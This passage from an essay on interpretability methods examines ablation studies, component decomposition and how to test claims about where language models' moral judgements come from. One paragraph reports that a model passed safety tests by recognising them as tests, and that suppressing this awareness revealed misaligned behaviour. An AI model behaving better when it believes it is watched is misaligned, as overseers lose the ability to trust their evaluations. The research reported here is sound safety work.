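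Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use random sets instead. Their method, COAR, does for components what datamodels do for training examples. It removes a random 5 or 10% of all the components, records the model's output on one input, and repeats this 50,000 to 200,000 times, depending on the model. A linear regression then gives each component a coefficient:

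> predicted output = constant + sum of the coefficients of the components still in place

Shah and colleagues tested whether the formula predicts the effect of removing sets that were not used in the regression. They removed 5% of the components at a time from an image classifier with 22,720 components. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single removals. When they removed 10% of the components, the correlations fell to 0.48 and 0.10. In this network, then, measuring every component separately would give a poor idea of what happens when many are missing.

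A targeted test of COAR was also encouraging. Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which half of the aeroplane pictures contained a small blue square, so it learned to mistake many other pictures with the square for aeroplanes. Removing 25 components that COAR identified raised the classifier's accuracy on pictures with the square from 37% to 84%, and lowered its accuracy on normal pictures by only one percentage point. The researchers had planted this pattern themselves and could check that it was gone, which is much harder with a moral norm that a model learned from the web.

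COAR's coefficients still depend on how many components are missing at a time. If a random 5% are missing, A and B are both absent in only about one run in 400. Each then gets a coefficient of about 0.05 if either component is enough, or about 0.95 if both are needed. If half the components were missing in each run, all of these coefficients would equal the Shapley values of 0.5. A low removal rate therefore hides redundancy almost as much as single removals do, while a high rate pushes the network further from any state it normally enters. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a sum of fixed contributions is the wrong kind of formula for a network full of interactions, but argue that it predicts well anyway, mostly in image models. They also applied the method to GPT-2 and Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft.

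### Components that serve many tasks

Removal effects also mislead because one part of a network can do several jobs. An attention head that carries the word "not" to later tokens will affect moral verdicts, since "he did not return the money" describes worse conduct than "he did return the money", but it will affect film reviews and logic puzzles too. Networks also seem to represent more properties than they have neurons, so unrelated properties have to share them.

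Li and Subramani measured how serious this is. For each of six tasks, including addition, science questions and completing a sentence with the right name, they scored every component on 1,000 examples and took the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made the list for at least half of the examples. They then asked how much of each example's own list this circuit covered (reuse), and whether removing the circuit hurt its own task more than removing the circuits of the other five tasks did (the specificity gap, in points of accuracy). They repeated everything with individual neurons as the units, and with two gradient-based scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP:

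| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent from one example to the next, but those found with EAP-IG were hardly specific to their task. Removing the addition circuit hurt performance on science questions about as much as removing the science circuit did. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but they included only a small fraction of the neurons the scores identified on any one example.

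The EAP-IG circuits had nonetheless passed a comparison with random components, which many studies of moral behaviour omit. On average, removing a circuit reduced accuracy on its task more than removing random components did, and the difference was 56% of the model's normal accuracy. This comparison can show that a set of components is important, but the set may be important for every task. Removing components selected for a different task is a more demanding control.

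Component size partly explains the lack of specificity. A feed-forward block is far larger than a head, yet both are ranked on the same list. Gemma 2 2B has 26 such blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits for each task contained between 20 and 24 of them on average. These circuits inevitably overlap, and too few blocks remain outside them for a properly matched random control. However, the Llama and Qwen circuits contained many more heads, and their EAP-IG gaps were also small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks.

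The components in a circuit depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while those EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

A follow-up experiment by Li and Subramani suggests why parts that recur across examples may not be the ones that determine the output. They used sparse autoencoders to split Gemma 2 2B's residual stream into features and tested the model on completing a sentence with the right name. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features common to at least half of the examples, but the right name became far less probable when they removed each example's own top features. They conclude that the common features represent the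 sentence's template, while the features that select the name vary with the example. Similarly, a search for neurons that respond to many prompts beginning "Is it wrong to" could find neurons that represent the template rather than those that determine the answer.

### Parts that allow removal in any combination

Heads and neurons are units of a network's design, and there is no reason why a function should fit neatly inside one. Bushnaq and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Goodfire, use a training procedure to find better units. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works roughly like this:

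1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, like a single rank of a LoRA adapter.
2. Train a second network to estimate how necessary each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1.
3. Weaken or remove the unnecessary pieces. Choose some combinations at random, and use an optimiser to search for others that do as much damage as possible.
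4. Adjust the pieces and the estimates until the output stays close to the original model's, with as few necessary pieces as possible.

Unlike an ordinary ablation, VPD searches for damaging combinations of removals. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a rating and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once could count both as unnecessary. VPD also tests removing only one, which changes the rating by 5, so it has to count both as necessary.

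VPD also partly distinguishes the two cases in the table above. If both parts are needed, VPD has to label both as necessary. If either part is enough, it has to label at least one as necessary, because removing both would destroy the behaviour. The basic requirement doesn't determine which one, so a part that VPD labels unnecessary may be an equally good source of the behaviour.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 1/120 the size of Llama 3.1 8B. They found around 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 necessary for any one token. Many of these pieces had a recognisable role, such as responding to opening brackets or to the word "it".

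Attention functions were often spread over several heads. Removing a single piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them. Removing one of those heads would remove part of this function and parts of several others, which may help explain why ablating heads so often gives untidy results.

Their most relevant example involves gender. Given "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways, once with the search for damaging combinations and once without it:

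| | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the other pieces removed | Probability with the other pieces removed in a damaging combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the search | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With the search | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces explain only part of the prediction, even though they pass the usual test of sufficiency and, on their own, predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. That test removes everything else, including the pieces that favour other words. When some of those are restored, the six no longer outweigh them, so something else in the intact model must suppress the competing words.

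The six pieces are still informative. One passes on information about the word "princess", and removing it from the intact model made "his" the most likely word. The corresponding pieces for "The prince lost" were less tied to gender, and when Bushnaq and colleagues used only those pieces on the princess prompt, the model predicted "his". They take this as a sign that the model defaults to the male pronoun. If so, part of a gendered association comes from what the model does when no particular signal is present, and a search for "male" neurons could miss it.

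VPD is at an early stage, and removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces still wrecks the model. After 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, compared with 67.2 for setting every weight matrix to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can exploit slight interference from parts that normally play almost no role, but they have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. Keeping only the necessary pieces also makes predictions worse, equivalent to undoing about 90% of the model's training.

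They also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, but they had chosen emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the edit.

### Moral judgements compared with narrow tasks

Closing a bracket, naming a sport and adding two numbers differ from moral questions because each has one right next token, and a researcher can change a word or two of the prompt and know exactly how the answer should change. Li and Subramani point out that their tasks include no open-ended writing or multi-step reasoning, and that models larger than their limit of four billion parameters may behave differently. Their figures may not carry over to moral judgement, but there are reasons to expect the same problems there, perhaps in a worse form.

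Removal effects can mislead because a moral verdict usually has several sources of support. A model might output that reading a friend's private messages is wrong because of privacy, because of trust between friends, or because the phrase "private messages" often appears near criticism. If each of these is enough by itself, removing the components involved in privacy won't change the verdict, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that privacy plays no part in it.

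The pattern may also change from act to act. For a parent who reads a young child's messages, the model might answer "wrong" only if privacy and trust both count against the act. Removing the privacy parts would then have an effect of 1 in the parent's case and 0 in the friend's. The average effect would be ½, which is not the effect in either case. A benchmark of several hundred dilemmas could mix dozens of such patterns, and the average effect would depend on how many dilemmas followed each one.

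Covering many kinds of moral question also makes it harder to show that the removed components are specific to moral judgment, because a researcher has to collect more of them, and a larger set is likely to include more of the network's general machinery. Li and Subramani's comparison suggests a control, which is to remove components selected for other kinds of evaluation, such as etiquette, film reviews or legal questions, and see whether moral verdicts change just as much. Hu and colleagues did something like this when they compared twelve sets of value neurons with one another.

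Finally, an open-ended answer gives a model more opportunities to recover. Both self-repair studies scored a single next token. In a longer answer, removing a head might have a large effect on the first token, changing it from "No" to "Well", but the answer could still list the friend's likely objections and reach the same verdict. A slight change in an early sentence could also lead to a different line of argument and change the verdict. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could write the first few sentences of the answer, keep them fixed, and measure how much the removal changes the verdict that follows.

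## From a changed answer to a learned regularity

Suppose a researcher removes an attention head and the model's condemnation ratings for wrongful acts fall by half. Removing random heads has no such effect, and later layers don't make up for the loss. She has good evidence that the head matters to these ratings, but she doesn't yet know what it contributes. Several learned regularities would produce the same fall, and they predict different ratings for acts she hasn't tested.

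Lin and Liu (2026) sum up the problem as "validation is not identification" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An ablation effect shows that something changed, but researchers need further assumptions to conclude which mechanism was responsible. Lin and Liu examined ten papers on the internals of models. Five treated a successful test as support for a causal claim without stating such assumptions, and three more did so with some caveats. A second check found no section on assumptions in any of 30 papers, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, so they could hardly have found one. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and concluded that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports.

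### Six other explanations

A fall in condemnation may have nothing to do with a moral rule. These are the main alternatives, with a test for each:

| What the removed part might affect | Test | Result that would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Rate unpleasant events that are nobody's fault, such as a burst pipe | These ratings become milder too |
| Topic | Rate a wrong act and a harmless one on the same topic, such as stealing a car and buying one | Both ratings shift by the same amount |
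| Answer format | Ask both "Is it wrong?" and "Is it acceptable?" | The model shifts towards the same word on both questions |
| Use of numbers | Reverse the scale, then ask which of two acts is worse | Ratings drift towards the same number on both scales, but the choices between acts stay the same |
| Instruction following | Compare the probabilities of "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is fine" in plain text, and give unrelated instructions | The plain-text preference survives, but the model follows other instructions less often |
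| General competence | Test arithmetic, grammar and the prediction of ordinary text | Performance falls on these as well |

The answer-format test uses two questions about the same act, "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it wrong?", to separate a preference for a word from a verdict on the act. If a head adds 1 to the score of "no", removing it shifts the model towards "yes" on both questions. The act then looks more acceptable on the first question and more wrong on the second. A study that used only one of the questions would wrongly report a moral effect.

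Sentiment is probably the hardest explanation to rule out, because most wrongful acts are also unpleasant to read about. The test prompts need to include wrongs that are pleasant to read about, such as a swindler's delightful holiday on his victims' savings, and good deeds that are unpleasant to read about, such as cleaning an infected wound. Several explanations can be true at once, so the researcher should check whether each effect exists and compare their sizes.

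### An invented case about theft

This example and its numbers are invented. A model rates acts from −10 (very wrong) to +10 (very good). A researcher replaces one attention head's output with its average over a balanced set of moral prompts. The average rating of 40 sentences containing "steal" or "stole" then rises from −8 to −4. Doing the same to each of 200 randomly chosen heads never moves that average by more than half a point.

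At least three explanations fit. The head may lower the rating of any act that harms someone, which would suggest a rule about harm. It may lower the rating whenever "steal" or "stole" appears. Or removing it may damage the model in a way that halves every rating. The researcher writes new sentences on which these explanations disagree:

| Sentence | Intact model | Without the head, if it carries harm | If it responds to "steal" | If removal does general damage |
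|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stole a student's only bicycle | −8 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| She rode off on a student's only bicycle and kept it | −8 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| She stole the show at the school play | +3 | +3 | +7 | +1.5 |
| She pushed a student down the steps | −8 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| She gave a student her old bicycle | +6 | +6 | +6 | +3 |

The original kind of sentence, in the top row, can't be used to distinguish the explanations. "Stole the show" is a compliment, so a head that responds to the word "stole" would lower its rating, and removing the head would raise that rating. The sentence about the gift tests for general damage, which should shrink praise as well as blame.

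Suppose the ratings without the head are −4, −4, +3, −8 and +6. The bicycle that she "rode off on" counts against the word-association explanation, and the gift counts against general damage as the explanation. The rating for pushing a student hasn't changed, so a general rule about harm fails too. The head seems to matter for how the model rates taking other people's things.

The researcher therefore tries more sentences. When the student has lent the bicycle, the rating is +1 with or without the head. When someone takes a pencil without asking, removing the head raises the rating from −5 to −1. The head's effect is also 4 points when the bicycle is taken without permission, which is a much larger loss, so the size of the loss doesn't seem to matter. If a few dozen sentences of each kind gave similar results, they would support the claim that, in short English sentences, the head lowers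 the model's rating of taking things without permission by about 4 points.

The model still rates stealing the bicycle −4 without the head, so other parts of the model must also lower the rating, and they may well respond to harm. The results also don't rule out that the head affects ratings of violence, because self-repair could hide its effect.

### Labels that fail on new wordings

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) shows how much new wordings can matter. The study looked for a direction that separates two ways of asking a moral question. One cites a social rule and asks whether an act is acceptable, while the other asks the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. Both had equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable acts, so a direction that separated them could not simply be tracking the verdict. In Qwen2.5 7B, the direction correlated at 0.90 with the way of asking and at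 only 0.03 with the verdict.

A probe based on this difference classified every question in the main test set correctly, but so did two classifiers that only counted words and word pairs. On 32 new questions written by hand, the probe got 19 right, the word counters got 16 and 14, and a simple keyword list got 24. Shi takes the probe's lead over the word counters as evidence that the probe encodes more than wording, but random guessing would get at least 19 right almost one time in five.

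Adding the direction changed the model's answers more than adding random directions did, but removing it had almost no selective effect. Shi therefore does not claim that the model needs the direction, and writes that a model whose activations separate the two kinds of question has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". If Shi had called the two ends of the direction "deontology" and "utilitarianism", readers would have thought the result showed much more.

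Moral categories may be especially prone to this problem because their members share so little vocabulary. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that one dataset files kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke weed under the same moral foundation, authority. As they trained BERT on more examples, up to 210,000, it kept getting better at classifying film reviews as positive or negative but improved little or not at all at recognising moral foundations in new examples. They argue that such a model classifies a new situation correctly only if it has learned from a similar one. BERT is old and small, and current models may do much better. Even so, if the test sentences resemble the ones used to find a component, an ablation study can't show whether the component responds to a moral category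 or to a set of familiar phrases.

### Verdicts that shift without any ablation

All these tests assume that the intact model has a reasonably stable verdict to explain. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested this by adding irrelevant material to moral questions. They collected 60 "distractors", half short texts and half images, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. A positive text describes a quiet breakfast with the newspaper, a neutral one brushing out an elaborate hairdo, and a negative one a foul-smelling drunk grabbing your sleeve at a railway station. They left out events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

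The researchers put each text before the question, joined by the word "Later". One benchmark has 687 dilemmas with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Another asks whether everyday behaviour is good, acceptable or wrong, and they used 500 of its situations. The table gives the average probability of choosing the better option in the dilemmas and of answering "It's wrong" about the everyday situations, in per cent:

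| Model | Better option: no text | Neutral text | Negative text | "It's wrong": no text | Neutral text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 44.2 | 51.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 56.2 | 43.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 55.0 | 61.2 | 86.5 |

Llama's choices fell by 30 points after a negative text and by 21 points after a neutral one, so about 70% of the drop came from adding any text. The other models' choices hardly changed on clear dilemmas. In 680 harder dilemmas, where both options break some moral rule, the texts shifted the models' choices by 10 to 21 points on average.

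The results for everyday situations are more worrying, because even GPT-4.1 became much harsher after a negative text. Gemma gave "It's wrong" a probability of 99.7% across 500 varied situations, which suggests that it had stopped distinguishing between them. It may have been responding to the drunk at the station instead. On 250 longer posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, the texts also changed verdicts, but in no consistent direction.

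Some of these shifts may be reasonable if the model is predicting what a person would do rather than judging what is right. The dilemmas ask "Which of the following would you do?", and a person might well behave worse after an unpleasant encounter. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3 4B reason before answering, it wrote in one case that the user might be in a bad mood because of the roommate in the distractor. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably prevent the shifts. Three of the four models are small and the fourth, GPT-4.1, is no longer current, so it is unknown how large the problem is in today's leading models.

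Ablation studies mostly use small open models like these. Suppose removing a head lowered Llama's rate of choosing the better option from 96% to 86%. Putting a paragraph about brushing hair before the question lowers it by twice as much. A researcher should therefore run the intact and ablated models on the same questions after several neutral openings. If the effect is close to 10 points every time, it is probably a property of the head. If it ranges from 1 to 20, the original figure applies only to one prompt layout.

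### Information that is present but unused

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, compares the base version of Gemma 3 4B with the instruction-tuned version, which was fine-tuned to follow requests. It uses 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each written in one version that is sympathetic to the person who acts and another that condemns them. The model has to answer whether the actions are justified, and its score is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No".

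| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe at telling the two versions apart | 92% | 97% |
| Average score for the sympathetic version minus the condemning one | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas in which the sympathetic version scored higher | 51% | 83% |
| Highest cosine between the framing direction and the "Yes" minus "No" direction | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The framing moved the tuned model from a firm "No" (about −12) to an even balance between "Yes" and "No", but barely moved the base model. Decoding alone would not reveal this difference, because the probe works almost equally well on both models. The base model's average shift was nearly zero, and its narrow confidence interval implies that most individual shifts were under one logit, rather than large shifts that cancelled out.

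To find out how the tuned model uses the framing, the researchers picked the ten attention heads whose outputs differed most between versions in the direction of "Yes". Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random sets of ten heads had almost no effect. This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose the heads for adding to this very difference and tested them on the same 100 dilemmas. Still, it shows that much of the framing's effect passes through a few late heads.

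*Decoded but Unused* also tests several rival explanations in the tuned model. The shift remained large (+10.78) in ten dilemmas matched for length, tone and emotional vocabulary, and fell to +6.19 in 40 dilemmas with the characters' names removed. Pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food, music and weather produced almost no alignment at the layer where moral framing produced the most (0.02 compared with 0.31). On the output side, the framing direction also aligned with other evaluative pairs, such as "good" and "bad" or "True" and "False", and much less with neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". The heads therefore seem to contribute to evaluation in general, not only to moral judgement.

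"Framing" may also be the wrong word for the difference between the versions. In one pair, the sympathetic version is the attacker's explanation that he has no other way to save his people, and the condemning version is a refugee boy's account of the attack. The two texts have different narrators and state different facts, so anyone's verdict might depend on which one they read.

The conclusion about the base model raises the same doubt as the Knobe-effect study, since a base model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer with "Yes" or "No". Asking it in the same format whether Paris is in France would help check this.

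Other evidence supports the part of the claim about what base models contain. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested seven base models on five moral foundations, and in all 35 combinations the activations separated text about the foundation from text about ordinary social norms. Decoding this information doesn't show whether the models use it, and an ablation on the tuned model alone wouldn't show whether instruction tuning created the information or only connected it to the answer. A study therefore needs decoding in both the base and tuned versions, as well as an intervention.

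### How much an attribution has to explain

Some researchers doubt that a study needs to name a regularity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now judge their work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a goal such as making future models safe. Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it was good at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The result was useful even though the researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

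By this standard, a developer might be satisfied if removing an attention head stopped a model from judging the same act more harshly when a foreigner commits it. If the removal works on new prompts and does no other harm, she may not care whether the head represented nationality or just responded to foreign names.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the search for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares a fix that nobody understands to changing software settings at random until a program works, which gives no warning of when it will break again. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. In the developer's case, removing a head that responds to foreign names would pass a test made up of foreign names, but the bias would return when a prompt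 mentioned someone's passport instead.

A commenter on Gao's post replies that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that self-repair makes even approximate explanations unreliable in practice. Gao responds to the objection that full understanding is too vague a goal by pointing to measurable progress. His team can explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas an earlier explanation of a similarly simple behaviour needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. However, his team did this in new models trained to be easy to explain, and he concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests.

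The leading laboratories have been moving towards a more pragmatic approach. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to break models down completely into interpretable parts. The team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

The two sides are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues accept that testing a falsifiable prediction is a good proxy task for understanding. They also say that a central difficulty in work on test awareness is showing that a change in behaviour comes from the missing awareness and isn't a side effect of the intervention. A success rate can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the direction represents.

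The broader a study's claim, the more it has to explain. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, requires a fair comparison with other methods before researchers claim control over a behaviour. If they claim a mechanism, they also need evidence about what the *unmodified* model computes, which a successful intervention may not provide. The developer who wants a repair can work to the standard for control, as long as she keeps checking the repair on new kinds of prompt. But a claim that a model follows a rule about taking other people's things predicts its answers in cases nobody has tried, so anyone who makes that claim has to test those predictions.

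### Designing a convincing study

The researcher in the theft example could turn her finding into a full study. Her claim is that one head lowers the model's rating of taking things without permission. Lin and Liu recommend listing the assumptions behind a causal claim, testing at least one, and explaining how the conclusion would change if they failed. One assumption here is that the head's output means the same thing in every sentence about taking. The study could then go as follows:

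1. State the predictions and pass marks in advance. For example, removing the head should raise ratings of taking without permission by at least 3 points and change ratings of other wrongs by less than 1.
2. Compare the head with a few hundred random heads, matched for layer and typical output size, and with heads selected for other kinds of evaluation, such as film reviews.
3. Replace the head's output in two ways: with its average over balanced moral prompts, and with its output on a matched sentence in which the owner gives permission.
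4. Have someone who hasn't seen the original sentences write new ones, including harmless uses of "steal" and thefts that avoid the word. Test them after several neutral openings.
5. Measure arithmetic, grammar, ratings of temperature and the following of unrelated instructions.
6. Weaken the head gradually before removing it completely.
7. Restore the missing signal from a different sentence.
8. Retrain without the text that is supposed to have taught the regularity.

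For the gradual removal, she can shrink the head's variation around its average:

> replacement = average + *k* × (normal output − average)

Here *k* falls from 1 (intact) to 0 (mean ablation). If later layers respond in proportion to the head's signal, ratings of theft should rise steadily as *k* falls. A sudden jump would suggest that later layers apply a threshold, and the total effect would then depend heavily on how close each sentence already was to that threshold.

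She uses restoration to test whether she has labeled the signal correctly. She runs the bicycle sentence again, replacing the head's average output with its output from "He pocketed a stranger's phone". If the head carries information about taking without permission, the condemnation should return, even though the two sentences share almost no words. The output from "He borrowed a friend's phone" should not restore it. If the output from "He punched a stranger" also restores the condemnation, the head carries something broader than theft, whatever the earlier tests suggested.

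To link the regularity to training data, she trains several small models on each of three versions of a corpus. One leaves out passages that criticise people for taking things, another leaves out the same amount of text that uses "steal" harmlessly, such as baseball reports, and the third leaves out random text. The replacement text should match the removed text in length and style, so that these don't vary with the moral content as they did in *Follow the Norm*. If her hypothesis is right, only the models trained without the critical passages will rate theft less harshly, and their ratings of violence will stay the same.

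She can't just check the same head in the new models, because a model that starts from different random weights may perform the same function in a different component. She has to repeat the search in each model and check whether it still contains a head that passes the restoration test. If the ratings of theft don't change, the models may be learning the same norm from the rest of the corpus. That result wouldn't undermine her claim about the head, but it would leave her claim about the data unproven.
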